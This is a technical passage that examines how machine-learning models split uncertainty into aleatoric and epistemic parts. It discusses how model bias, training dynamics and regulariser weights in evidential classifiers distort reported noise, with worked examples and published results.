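Kendall and Gal tried the variance output and test-time dropout separately and together. On Make3D, a set of photographs with laser-measured distances, the variance output cut the average relative error from 0.167 to 0.149, and dropout cut it to 0.162. Using both also gave 0.149, but the root-mean-square error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, rose from 3.92 to 4.08.

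For labelling the contents of images, using both techniques raised the overlap between predicted and true regions from 67.1% to 67.5% on street scenes and from 36.5% to 37.3% on indoor scenes. The variance output accounted for most of these small gains.

The uncertainty maps looked sensible. Reported noise was high for distant objects, reflective surfaces and the edges where one object hides another. Epistemic uncertainty was high for things rare in the training photographs, such as people.

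Kendall and Gal also concluded that epistemic uncertainty increases on unfamiliar data but aleatoric uncertainty does not. Their depth network's results support this. When they switched its test images from Make3D to a set of indoor photographs, its epistemic variance rose from 2.78 to 4.87 while its aleatoric variance fell from 0.485 to 0.461. But when they tested the street-scene network on indoor photographs, its aleatoric entropy more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. Indoor scenes may be more ambiguous, so this rise isn't necessarily an error, but it contradicts their general conclusion. Bickford Smith and colleagues list that conclusion among the misleading claims in Kendall and Gal's paper.

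Kendall and Gal also found that a model with only a variance output and a model with only dropout ranked pixels by uncertainty in nearly the same order. They suggest that when a model estimates only one kind of uncertainty, that estimate compensates for the missing kind. If so, the variance output of a single network reflects some epistemic uncertainty as well as noise.

### What the aleatoric term measures

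The aleatoric term is the average of the noise each model predicts. Neither formula compares this average with the true noise, and the two are guaranteed to match only if the models are correct.

For the classifiers that output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the reported noise is 0.325 nats whatever the true probabilities are. The true noise is also 0.325 nats if either classifier is right, but it is 0.693 nats if the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.5) and zero if the first class is certain.

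The split can also be wrong when the classifiers agree. Suppose both output (0.5, 0.5) but the true distribution is (0.9, 0.1). The formula then gives 0.693 nats of noise and no epistemic uncertainty, even though the true noise is 0.325 nats and both classifiers are badly wrong. Alamri and colleagues derive a version of the formula with a third term, the bias, which measures the distance between the average prediction and the truth. Here the bias is 0.511 nats. The usual split leaves it out because it can't be calculated without knowing the true distribution.

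In simulations with 1 to 1,000 observations, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that mutual information could be a poor estimate of the long-run fall in uncertainty. It was better at estimating how much information one more observation would provide about the model's parameters.

That may explain why, in their active-learning experiments, choosing points by mutual information worked better than choosing them by total entropy, even though total entropy tended to be the better estimate of the long-run fall in uncertainty. A score can be useful for choosing the next point to label if it reflects how much the model will learn from that point, even if it doesn't accurately measure reducible uncertainty.

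### The case against entropy and mutual information

Wimmer and colleagues argue that expected entropy and mutual information are unsuitable measures even when calculated exactly. They list properties that good measures should have and show that these two lack several.

Total entropy depends only on the average prediction, so Ben and Cara have the same total although Cara knows much more. This is reasonable, since neither of them can predict the next toss better than the other, though some people count it as a flaw.

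A stronger complaint is that people want a measure of ignorance, but mutual information measures disagreement among the candidate models, which is why it ranks Cara above Ben.

Mutual information depends on where the candidates lie as well as how far apart they are. If two classifiers give a class probabilities of 40% and 60%, the mutual information is 0.020 nats. If they give 80% and 100%, it rises to 0.075 nats, although the gap is the same. Wimmer and colleagues compare belief spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 with belief spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85, and report values of 0.04 and 0.08 bits. Direct calculation gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits, so the effect in their example is real but small.

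They are also wrong that mutual information can fail to rise when belief spreads out around a fixed average. Such a spread always lowers the expected entropy and leaves the total entropy unchanged, so mutual information must rise. Their example doesn't hold the average fixed, but moves it from 0.7 to 0.5. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024), which Wimmer co-wrote, proves that entropy measures computed separately for each class behave this way under such a spread. With two classes, those measures are twice the standard ones.

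Their most serious objection concerns the aleatoric term. Ben can infer only that the noise in his coin is between 0 and 1 bit. The formula gives 0.72 bits, which is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true noise and suggests knowledge he doesn't have. Someone who knew that the coin came from a factory that made coins of every bias in equal numbers would also get 0.72, but for them it would be a well-founded average.

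Wimmer and colleagues also doubt that the two parts should add up to the total. They argue that a learner's total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum before it sees any data. If both are measured on the same scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty then gives an estimate of zero noise, even for a fair coin. They conclude that with ideal measures the difference would be at best a lower bound on the true noise.

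They then tested the standard formulas on small images, using ensembles of ten networks and a Laplace approximation. The Laplace approximation trains one network and places a bell curve of plausible parameters around the result. In three of the four combinations of method and dataset, reported noise started high and fell as the training set grew. When they shrank the images to about 3 by 3 pixels, reported noise rose as it should, but epistemic uncertainty mostly stayed very low even though accuracy fell sharply.

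The choice of method also changed the split. For models trained on rectangles, both the Laplace approximation and the ensemble gave higher uncertainty on random polygons. The Laplace approximation put nearly all of the increase in the epistemic part, while the ensemble raised both parts. Giving each network in an ensemble more capacity considerably lowered the estimated noise, although the data had not changed.

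### Choosing another measure

*probly* (2026), a paper on software for uncertainty-aware machine learning, still describes the entropy split as standard practice. It also lists alternatives proposed in response to Wimmer and colleagues, including measures based on variance, on distances between distributions and on other ways of scoring predictions.

Sale and colleagues apply the law of total variance to one class at a time. If θ is the probability of a class, which varies between models, then

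θ̄(1 − θ̄) = average of θ(1 − θ) (aleatoric) + variance of θ (epistemic)

where θ̄ is the average of θ. For the classifiers that output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each class has a total of 0.25, made up of 0.09 aleatoric and 0.16 epistemic. The epistemic share is 64%, compared with 53% under the entropy split, although the predictions are identical.

This measure depends only on the spread of the probabilities, so the epistemic part stays the same if the two classifiers' predictions move from 40% and 60% to 80% and 100%. It doesn't resolve the complaint about ignorance, because Cara's epistemic variance is 0.25 and Ben's is only 0.083. The total uncertainty still depends only on the average prediction.

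Variance can understate disagreement about rare classes, as *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) explains. Suppose two models give a rare disease probabilities of 0% and 2%, and a common one 40% and 60%. The variance is 0.0001 for the rare disease and 0.01 for the common one, a hundred times larger, even though only one of the models rules out the rare disease. Toure and Stephens divide each variance by twice the average probability, which gives 0.005 and 0.01. Summed over the classes, their scores approximate mutual information. However, the score again depends on where the probabilities lie, which Wimmer and colleagues had counted as a fault.

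Alamri and colleagues reply that each measure follows from a choice of loss, so lists of desirable properties are the wrong place to start. Their argument extends the decision-based approach of Bickford Smith and colleagues. Sale and colleagues show how a loss also produces an additive split. The total uncertainty is the lowest loss you can expect when you know only the second-order distribution. The aleatoric part is the loss you could expect if you first learned the true probabilities, and the epistemic part is the difference. Log-likelihood gives the entropy split and squared error gives the variance split, so an additive split of this kind always requires a choice of loss.

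The split also depends on what someone plans to deploy. Alamri and colleagues consider a person who trains several models but will use only one. Disagreement among the models is then uncertainty about which to use, so it counts as epistemic. If the person instead deploys the models' average as a single predictor, the same disagreement becomes part of that predictor's entropy, which people conventionally call aleatoric. For the two disagreeing classifiers, the reported aleatoric uncertainty would rise from 0.325 to 0.693 nats with the same models and data.

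This reply addresses the complaints about conflict and location well, since it is reasonable for different losses to produce different results. It does not address the objection to the aleatoric term, because that term is still an average over the models' own predictions under any loss.

For some tasks, the choice of measure hardly matters. Sale and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on pictures of clothing and tested whether epistemic uncertainty could be used to identify handwritten digits as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.895 with mutual information and 0.882 with variance. In a test with colour photographs, it was 0.760 with mutual information and 0.761 with variance.

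The choice of measure can matter more when some mistakes are worse than others. Toure and Stephens used 39,970 retinal photographs to test ways of deciding which cases a model should refer to a doctor. Their risk score was based on how often the model labeled sight-threatening disease as safe in the cases it did not refer. Choosing referrals with their measure for the dangerous classes reduced this risk by 34.7% compared with mutual information and by 56.2% compared with variance. Across all their experiments, though, the method of approximating the distribution over models affected the results at least as much as the choice of measure.

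## How a model's own errors are reported as noise

Every measure in the last section starts from the noise level that each model predicts. A model learns this level from its residuals, the gaps between its predictions and the recorded outcomes, and those gaps contain the model's own error as well as noise.

Suppose a model predicts £300,000 for a flat that sells for £330,000. Perhaps the buyer haggled badly, or perhaps the model missed something in the listing that is worth £30,000. If f(x) is the true average price for listing x and μ(x) is the model's prediction, then

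y − μ(x) = [y − f(x)] + [f(x) − μ(x)]

The first bracket is noise and the second is model error, but the sales records show only their sum.

If no two listings are the same, the data contain only one price per input, and two opposite explanations fit them equally well. The true price function could pass exactly through every sale, with no noise, or every home could have the same average price, with all the variation being noise. More sales won't rule out either explanation if every listing is still unique.

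Repeated sales would let us measure the noise without relying on a model's predictions. When two homes have identical listings, they share the same average price f(x), which cancels if we subtract one sale price from the other. If these differences have a standard deviation of £14,000, the noise in a single price has a standard deviation of about £10,000. Without repeats, people usually assume that similar listings have similar average prices, and use sales of similar homes instead. The split between noise and model error then depends on whether that assumption is true.

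### A constant fitted to a sine wave

Suppose the data follow y = sin(x) plus noise with variance 0.01, with x spread evenly from 0 to 2π, and we fit a model that can output only one mean and one variance for all inputs.

The best constant mean is 0, because the wave is above and below zero equally often. To find the variance v, minimise the average of r²/(2v) + ½ log v, where r is the residual. Setting the derivative to zero gives v = average of r². Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *One Step Closer to Unbiased Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, use this short derivation to show what the fitted variance contains:

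expected reported noise = true noise + average squared model error

The square of a sine wave averages 0.5 over a full period, so the model's noise estimate is 0.51, and 98% of that is the model's own error.

Collecting more data does not help. The fitted constant varies between training samples with a variance of 0.51/n, which is about 0.005 for 100 points and 0.00005 for 10,000. The members of an ensemble therefore make almost identical predictions, even if each is trained on its own resample of the data. As n grows, the split approaches 0.51 aleatoric and zero epistemic, and a reader would conclude that there was nothing left to learn.

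As with the houseboat loans, checking the total against held-out data would not reveal the mistake. A coverage check would find that the model's 95% range, from −1.40 to 1.40, contains practically every outcome, because the wave never goes beyond 1 and the noise is small. This would show that the bell curve has the wrong shape, but not how much of its width is noise.

The data contain enough information to find the true noise variance, but the constant model can't use it. With 1,000 evenly spaced points, the sine changes by at most 0.006 between neighbours, so half the average squared difference between neighbouring observations is very close to the true value of 0.01.

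If aleatoric uncertainty is defined as what the best model in the class cannot remove, 0.51 is correct, but the value then depends on the choice of model as much as on the data.

Model error can also make the reported noise too low. Zhang and colleagues' formula treats the prediction as fixed, but a flexible model can fit the noise in its training data, which makes the residuals too small. A least-squares fit with 50 free parameters and 100 points would give about half the true noise variance, even if the model could represent the true function.

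Zhang and colleagues propose a correction that estimates the noise in each training label and keeps the average of these estimates at zero. With plenty of data and constant noise, it replaces the average squared error in the formula with the variance of the error, which removes any error that is the same everywhere. It would not change the result in the sine example, where the errors already average zero and their variance is 0.5.

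Agreement within an ensemble is also weak evidence because it can depend on the networks' random starting parameters. Young shows that, in an exactly solvable case where the networks fit every training point, their disagreement is proportional to the square of the scale of those parameters. Doubling this scale, which is a hyperparameter, would quadruple the reported epistemic uncertainty without changing how much the data leave unknown.

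### Five sources of epistemic uncertainty

Modern networks can represent almost any function, so the constant model may look like an unfair example. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that the same leak occurs in flexible models. They list five sources of epistemic uncertainty:

| Source | What differs | House-price example |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | The best model in the class and the truth | A straight line fitted to a curved relationship |
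| Estimation bias | The average trained model and the best in the class | A regulariser that pulls all predictions towards the average price |
| Data uncertainty | Models trained on different samples | The 12 recorded houseboats happened to be cheap |
| Procedural uncertainty | Training runs on the same sample | Two random starts lead to different predictions |
| Distributional uncertainty | The training data and the cases met in use | Prices after a crash that the records don't cover |

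Expected squared error is the sum of noise, squared bias and variance. Bias is the amount by which trained models miss the truth on average, and it consists of approximation error and estimation bias. The standard split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty has no term for squared bias. A model learns its noise estimate from its residuals, which include the bias, so the squared bias ends up in the reported noise.

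A flexible network may have almost no approximation error, but training it on limited data requires some regularisation, which causes estimation bias. In the sine wave example, suppose the model can now output a·sin(x), so that a = 1 gives the exact truth. Training picks the a that minimises the average squared error plus λa², then sets the variance to the average squared residual. With unlimited data, a = 1/(1 + 2λ) and the reported noise is 0.01 + ½(1 − a)².

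| λ | Fitted a | Reported noise | Share due to model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.010 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.024 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.135 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.330 | 97% |

Every row uses the same data, and an ensemble would report no epistemic uncertainty in any row. Defining noise as the error left by the best model in the class doesn't help here, because that model leaves no error.

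Held-out data would show that λ = 0 is best in this example. But in most real problems, some regularisation lowers the held-out error because it reduces variance more than it increases squared bias. Even a well-chosen λ therefore usually leaves some bias in the reported noise. If the training loss is a sum over data points rather than an average, a fixed λ matters less as the dataset grows, and this bias shrinks.

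### How eight methods handled a known function

Jiménez and colleagues tested eight methods on a function they chose, sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) for x between 0 and 1, with noise of standard deviation x². The function is hard to fit on the left, where the noise is tiny, because it goes through about seven and a half waves before x = 0.4. It is smooth further right, but the noise there is large.

The training set also has few inputs from the hard region. About six of the waves lie below x = 0.1, where the sampling rule puts only 3% of the points, or roughly 15 out of 500. With so few points per wave, neighbouring points are poor substitutes for repeated measurements at the same input.

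One method was a heteroscedastic Gaussian process, which lets the noise vary with the input. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian method that assigns probabilities to functions, using a rule for how similar the outputs at nearby inputs should be. The version tested has one smoothness setting for the whole input range. A setting that suits the right-hand side will probably make the waves on the left look like scatter, and the method did report too much noise there. It also reported little epistemic uncertainty.

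For comparison, they built a reference by drawing 20 datasets and training ten networks on each. These are some of the averages over the test inputs:

| Method | Epistemic variance, 100 points | Epistemic variance, 500 points | Bias, 100 points | Bias, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.084 | 0.044 |
| Ensemble on the same data | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| Test-time dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.190 | 0.119 |
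| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.194 | 0.172 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.179 | 0.129 |

Jiménez and colleagues point out that bias is often larger than the epistemic estimate and largely unrelated to it. The table gives bias in the units of y and variance in squared units, so the two are not directly comparable, but the bias is still often larger after squaring. With 500 points, the squared bias is 0.010 for the ensemble and 0.030 for the Gaussian process, and it exceeds the epistemic variance for six of the eight methods.

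An earlier version of their paper concludes from this that reported noise can be wrong even when epistemic uncertainty is low, although people often say it can be trusted then. In the hard region, more data reduced the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty, but its predictions were still wrong and it still reported the error as noise.

A method could also report high epistemic uncertainty and still estimate the noise inaccurately. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method for sampling plausible parameters, had by far the highest epistemic variance in the table, but with 500 points its reported noise was off by 1.94 on average, compared with 0.12 for the ensemble.

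The experiment is stronger evidence that bias gets into reported noise than that regularisation is the cause. It varies the method and the number of points but not the strength of a regulariser, and most methods would fit six waves poorly with only 15 points anyway. The calculation with a·sin(x) isolates the effect of regularisation, but in a far simpler model.

Jiménez and colleagues also used records of 1.2 million New York taxi trips to predict how long each trip took. They split the records into 100 separate samples, trained five networks on each, and measured how much the predictions varied. The total epistemic variance was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from randomness in training. The estimate from an ensemble trained on a single sample was 0.0083, which mostly left out the part due to the choice of sample. The estimate was still too low, at 0.0082, when each member was trained on a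 resample of the data, although resampling should have helped.

The ensemble inflated the noise much less on the taxi data. Its average predicted noise differed by only 0.0004 from the estimated true value of 0.122. However, that estimate was itself the noise predicted by networks trained on all the trips, so the comparison would not reveal any error those networks shared with the ensemble.

### How far the criticism reaches

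Jiménez and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty cannot be represented completely, because a second-order distribution is formed without access to the truth and so cannot include the bias. They acknowledge the objection that epistemic uncertainty was never meant to measure bias, but argue that leaving bias out makes the split unreliable, since the bias then appears as noise.

This answer is convincing for ensembles and the usual approximations, but "unattainable" is too strong in general. If a Bayesian's starting beliefs are correct, the variance of their updated beliefs equals the squared error they should expect, including error from smoothing too much. Someone who thought a rapidly oscillating function was likely would remain very uncertain about the left-hand side. But nobody can confirm the starting beliefs from the same scarce data, and practical methods only approximate the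 calculation.

The abstract of *Position* that ICML, a machine-learning conference, listed in 2026 criticizes "second-order decomposition-based approaches". It accepts current epistemic estimates in high-stakes decisions only if developers acknowledge, and users understand, the estimates' limits. It does not claim that total uncertainty is useless or that an epistemic score cannot rank cases.

### Training that neglects the hard points

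A network's predicted noise can also include its own errors even when it could fit the data and has no strong regulariser. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained networks on y = 0.4 sin(2πx) with a noise standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained with squared error reached the best possible fit within 100,000 updates. A network with a variance output, trained with negative log-likelihood, still missed part of the curve after 10 million.

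The cause is the gradient, which tells training how far and in which direction to move each output. For the mean, the gradient of the negative log-likelihood is

(μ − y)/σ²

Suppose the network misses one point by 1 and predicts σ = 1, and misses another by 0.1 and predicts σ = 0.1. The gradients are 1 and 10, so the point with the smaller error has ten times the influence. Under squared error they would be 1 and 0.1.

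In the sine experiment, the network first learned roughly the best straight line and raised its predicted variance to match the residuals. Errors above and below the line balanced, so training did little to bend it. When one part of the curve began to fit, the predicted variance there shrank, which gave those points more influence on training and the rest less. Seitzer and colleagues call this "rich get richer". By the end, the poorly fitted points affected training about as much as if they had been sampled a hundred times less often.

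The constant model estimated the noise at 0.51 because no constant could fit the data better. Here the true curve still has the lowest loss, but training takes far too long to reach it. Until then, the network predicts high noise in the neglected region, although the true noise there is as low as anywhere else.

Giving noisy points less influence helps with mislabelled examples. But in a task of predicting how an object would slide, Seitzer and colleagues found that the neglected points were the most important, because they recorded the physical interactions.

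Their remedy multiplies each point's loss by σ²ʷ, where w is the weighting exponent, a hyperparameter between 0 and 1. Training treats this factor as a fixed number, so the network cannot lower the loss by changing it. The gradient for the mean becomes

(μ − y)/σ²⁻²ʷ

An exponent of 0 gives the ordinary gradient. With an exponent of 1, the variance cancels out, so the mean trains as it would under squared error. At 0.5, the two points in the example above have equal influence.

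Seitzer and colleagues tested the exponent on the sliding object and on 12 small datasets from UCI, a standard public repository. The last two columns show on how many datasets each setting was statistically indistinguishable from the best method they tried.

| Weighting exponent | Root-mean-square error, sliding object | Log-likelihood, sliding object | Among the best on error, of 12 | Among the best on log-likelihood, of 12 |
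|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0192 | 7.97 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.0107 | 9.03 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.0064 | 9.28 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 0.0087 | 6.61 | 8 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.0074 | 6.58 | 9 | 2 |

An exponent of 0.5 is the recommended starting point, but it does not improve results on every dataset. On a yacht dataset, the average error rose from 1.22 with an exponent of 0 to 2.35 with 0.5. For estimating depth from photographs, the error fell slightly, from 0.385 to 0.379, but the log-likelihood worsened from −4.52 to −7.50. Replacing the bell curve with a Student's t-distribution, which allows for uncertainty about the variance itself, generally gave better log-likelihoods but less accurate predictions.

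Jiménez and colleagues object that, even with the weighting, the expected reported noise still equals the true noise plus the squared model error. They are right, but a better-fitted mean makes the squared error smaller. The weighting can fix slow training, but not a model that is too simple or too heavily regularised.

### Protecting the mean from the variance

Even with an exponent of 1, the variance output can make the predicted mean less accurate if the two share layers, because training adjusts those layers to suit both. In *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022) multiply the mean's gradient by the predicted variance, which turns it into the squared-error gradient, and stop the variance's gradient from altering the shared layers.

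With the same random seed, the mean then receives the same updates as in a network with no variance output. Stirn and colleagues use this to prove that adding the variance output cannot make the mean less accurate. It cannot make the mean more accurate either. In some of their tests on gene-targeting data, a weighting exponent of 0.5 did slightly better than the mean-only network, with an error of 0.272 against 0.279.

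Their method matched the best error on all 11 UCI datasets tested, while the ordinary loss did so on one. Among the largest differences was the result on ship engine data, where the error was 0.025 for their method, 0.026 with a weighting exponent of 1, 0.159 with an exponent of 0.5 and 0.533 with the ordinary loss. Neither of their two changes worked well alone.

They report that their variance estimates are the best calibrated on eight of the 11 datasets, but they compare only models whose means are as accurate as the mean-only network's. On the Boston housing data, the ordinary network had a lower calibration error than theirs (0.010 versus 0.030), but they excluded it because its predictions were less accurate.

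Zhang and colleagues make a related complaint that researchers who propose ways to separate the two uncertainties, including Seitzer and Stirn, usually judge their methods by prediction error rather than by the gap between reported and true noise.

Stirn and colleagues partly measured that gap. They trained a network to compress and rebuild clean pictures of handwritten digits. It predicted high variance along the edges of the digits, where compression loses detail. Because the pictures were clean, this variance reflected model error. They then added a patch of noise to each picture, at an angle that depended on the digit, and trained a second network on the noisy pictures. Subtracting the first network's variance from the second's recovered the patches.

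The subtraction works if both networks make the same errors, because those errors cancel. It also requires clean data, which people rarely have. For the gene-targeting data, Stirn and colleagues used averages of repeated experiments as the clean version. An average of k repeats still contains 1/k of the noise variance, so with three repeats the subtraction would recover only two-thirds of that variance.

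### When the method changes both parts

In an early experimental test, *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori, 2022) found that reported noise depends on the method used to estimate epistemic uncertainty, so it does not measure only the data.

One study trained several kinds of network on 1,000 points from a wave whose height and noise both grow with x, for x between 0 and 10. It then tested them on x between 10 and 15, which are out-of-distribution inputs, unlike any in the training data. The true noise has a standard deviation about 50% higher at 15 than at 10. An ensemble predicted constant noise over this range, while a single network with a variance output predicted rising noise.

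The single network was closer to the truth, but its evidence was no better. There are no observations beyond 10, so the noise reported there depends on how a network happens to extend the pattern it learned. In a real application, nobody would know which extension was right.

Changing the loss also affected both the aleatoric and epistemic estimates. With a weighting exponent of 0.5, epistemic uncertainty outside the training range rose for the ensemble but fell for Flipout, a method that adds random perturbations to a network's parameters. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori judge ensembles with this loss to be the best combination for regression, based mostly on plots of this one curve.

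They also trained networks to recognise emotions in photographs of faces. Ten people had labelled each photograph, so the spread of labels indicated how ambiguous it was, independently of the networks. On the five most ambiguous test photographs, Flipout attributed nearly all the uncertainty to the aleatoric part and almost none to the epistemic part, even where it chose the wrong emotion. The other methods estimated different amounts of epistemic uncertainty for the same faces.

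Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori attribute Flipout's near-zero epistemic uncertainty to its design, which reduces randomness during training, and advise against using Flipout to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. But they had disabled its prior, the term in the loss that normally keeps the perturbations from shrinking towards zero. Without that term, training can lower the loss by making the perturbations negligible, which leaves almost no variation between predictions. The near-zero uncertainty may therefore come from that setting rather than from Flipout itself.

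## When a loss weight sets the reported noise in evidential classification

Disabling one term in Flipout's loss may have removed nearly all of its epistemic uncertainty. In evidential classification, the weight on a similar term affects both the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, and we can calculate exactly how.

### Dirichlet networks

Suppose a network predicts whether a house will sell within a month. An ordinary classifier outputs one probability of a sale, while an evidential classifier outputs two positive numbers, the parameters of a Beta distribution over that probability. One run of one network therefore gives a distribution, like Anna's or Ben's.

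With more than two classes, the Beta distribution becomes a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter per class. If q₁ to q_K are candidate probabilities for the K classes and α₁ to α_K are the parameters, its density is proportional to

q₁^(α₁ − 1) × q₂^(α₂ − 1) × … × q_K^(α_K − 1)

When every parameter is 1, the exponents are zero and the distribution is flat. As with the coin, each label a Bayesian sees adds 1 to its class's parameter. The sum of the parameters is the pseudo-count.

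The entropy formula then gives the split in three steps:

1. Divide each parameter by the pseudo-count to get the predicted probabilities. Their entropy is the total uncertainty.
2. Average the entropy of the candidate probabilities over the Dirichlet distribution. This is the reported noise. If S is the pseudo-count, it equals ψ(S + 1) − Σ (α_k/S) ψ(α_k + 1), where ψ is the digamma function, which standard software can compute.
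3. Subtract the reported noise from the total to get the epistemic part, which is the mutual information.

With parameters of 10 for a sale and 2 for no sale, the predicted chance of a sale is 83%, the reported noise is 0.412 nats, and the epistemic part is 0.038 nats.

The training data record only whether each house sold, so they contain no correct parameters for the network to copy. It has to learn them by minimising a loss. A common choice, for a house with label y, is

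average of −log q_y over the Dirichlet + λ × divergence of the Dirichlet from the flat one

The first term measures how well the candidate probabilities fit the label. The second, the regulariser, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same.

### Where training leads

Shen and colleagues worked out what a network learns from this loss if it has unlimited data, can output any parameters for any input, and reaches the minimum in training.

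Take all the houses with one particular listing x, and let p_k be the true probability of class k for that listing. Averaged over their labels, the fit term is the average of −Σ p_k log q_k over the Dirichlet. Now divide the whole loss by λ, which doesn't change where its minimum is. The fit term becomes the average of

−log [q₁^(p₁/λ) × … × q_K^(p_K/λ)]

The divergence from a flat distribution is the average logarithm of the network's own density, plus a constant. Adding the two gives the average of

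log [network's density / (q₁^(p₁/λ) × … × q_K^(p_K/λ))]

plus a constant. Apart from another constant, this is the divergence between the network's distribution and one whose density is proportional to the product in the denominator. That product has the form of a Dirichlet density with exponents p_k/λ. The loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs

α_k = 1 + p(k|x)/λ

The size of the training set doesn't appear in this formula. On a poster about the work, Shen and colleagues call the result a "made-up target".

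They also show that several methods with different justifications share it. Belief Matching uses the loss above, and Posterior Networks use one that differs only by a constant when the starting distribution is flat. Reverse Prior Networks use an explicit target, which adds a fixed number, typically 100 or 1,000, to the parameter of the observed class. This number plays the same role as 1/λ.

The formula does not cover every evidential classifier. The 2018 method by Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, which gave the field its name, measures fit by squared error instead of log-likelihood. With two classes, the same derivation gives a bell curve centred on the true probability, with variance λ/4 before truncation to the range 0 to 1. The network has to approximate this curve with a Beta distribution. The spread still depends on λ and not on the amount of data, but it doesn't correspond to a simple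 count of labels. Evidential regression uses other losses.

### Labels that nobody saw

Suppose 90% of houses with a certain listing sell within a month. The true noise is the entropy of (0.9, 0.1), which is 0.325 nats. With unlimited data, the network's output depends on λ as follows:

| λ | Parameters | Predicted chance of a sale | Reported noise, in nats | Epistemic part, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
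| 1 | 1.9 and 1.1 | 63% | 0.519 | 0.138 |
| 0.1 | 10 and 2 | 83% | 0.412 | 0.038 |
| 0.01 | 91 and 11 | 89% | 0.337 | 0.005 |

A Bayesian who started from a flat curve and saw ten such houses, nine of which sold, would also have parameters of 10 and 2. If 90 out of 100 had sold, the parameters would be 91 and 11. These match the last two rows of the table, but the Bayesian gets them from seeing 10 or 100 labels, while the network gets them after seeing a million.

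The weight λ therefore sets a pseudo-count. The flat starting distribution contributes K imaginary observations, one for each class, and λ adds another 1/λ. The network outputs the uncertainty that would be appropriate after seeing 1/λ labels for this listing, regardless of how many there actually were.

For a single coin tossed N times, setting λ to 1/N would give the exact Bayesian answer. But the loss normally includes the regulariser once for every training example, so the fit term and the regulariser grow together and their balance stays the same. In ordinary Bayesian learning, the prior counts once for the whole dataset, so its influence fades as the dataset grows.

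One could shrink λ as the dataset grows, but with house listings it is unclear how fast. Out of a million sales, perhaps 300,000 are informative about a terraced house in a large city and 12 about a houseboat. The two homes would need different values of λ, and choosing λ for each listing would require already knowing how informative the data are about that listing, which is what the epistemic part was supposed to measure.

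The error in the reported noise can go either way:

| True chance of a sale | True noise | Reported at λ = 1 | Reported at λ = 0.1 | Reported at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.500 | 0.252 | 0.051 |
| 90% | 0.325 | 0.519 | 0.412 | 0.337 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.553 | 0.653 | 0.688 |

At λ = 1, the reported noise is almost the same for a listing that always sells and one that sells half the time. The order is still correct in every column, which matters to people who use reported noise only to rank cases.

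The epistemic part is nearly the same for all three listings. At λ = 0.1 it is 0.035, 0.038 and 0.040 nats from top to bottom. These small differences come from the true probabilities, not from the number of houses of each kind in the training data.

### Tests on photographs

Real networks are trained imperfectly on limited data, so they may not behave as the formula predicts. Shen and colleagues tested four methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The methods were Belief Matching, a Reverse Prior Network, a Posterior Network and a later variant of it, the Natural Posterior Network.

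The first experiment varied the training set from roughly 1,000 to 10,000 photographs and measured the average mutual information on held-out photographs. Test accuracy rose as the training set grew, but the epistemic uncertainty of all four methods stayed almost constant.

This result is striking for the original Posterior Network because its parameters are meant to work like actual counts. The network estimates how densely the training examples cluster around an input and multiplies that density by the number of examples. But the loss still pushes the parameters toward the same fixed target, and the density estimate can adjust to reach it.

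The flat curve covers only a tenfold range, so alone it would be weak evidence about unlimited data. The derivation covers that case, and the experiment shows that trained networks have the same problem. The two agree only loosely, though. The plot of epistemic uncertainty has a scale marked from 0.01 to 0.1, but with ten classes and the paper's default λ of 0.0001, the formula gives less than 0.0005 nats. Unless this experiment used a much larger λ, the networks were still far from their target.

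The second experiment kept the data fixed and varied λ from 0.001 to 0.1. Reported noise changed with λ for all four methods. For a photograph that everyone would label the same way, the true noise is zero, and the formula predicts these values:

| λ | Predicted noise for an unambiguous photograph, in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 1.49 |

The maximum noise with ten classes is 2.30 nats, so at λ = 0.1 the model would report nearly two-thirds of that for a perfectly clear picture of a truck. The distortion is larger than with two classes because the flat distribution adds ten imaginary observations, nine of them for the wrong classes. Shen and colleagues found similar behaviour with small networks trained on three clusters of points in a plane.

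### What follows from the effect of λ

Changing λ does not change p(y|x), so the true noise stays the same. If the reported noise still depends on λ with unlimited data, it cannot be an estimate of the true noise in the usual sense, because even perfect information about the labels would not make it correct.

The condition about unlimited data is essential. With 50 sales, any regulariser will affect any estimate, which is fine if the effect fades as sales accumulate. The derivation shows whether the effect fades or persists, but an experiment that varies λ on one finite dataset, like the one with CIFAR-10, cannot.

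In the ideal case, these networks learn the true probabilities, and the error comes from the standard way of calculating the noise from the Dirichlet. At λ = 0.1, the parameters for the 90% listing are 10 and 2. Subtracting the 1 that the flat distribution contributed to each leaves 9 and 1, which are in the correct ratio and give the true noise of 0.325 nats. The same correction works at any λ. But the corrected figure is just the entropy of one predicted distribution, which an ordinary classifier trained by log-likelihood also provides. It doesn't measure what the network has yet to learn.

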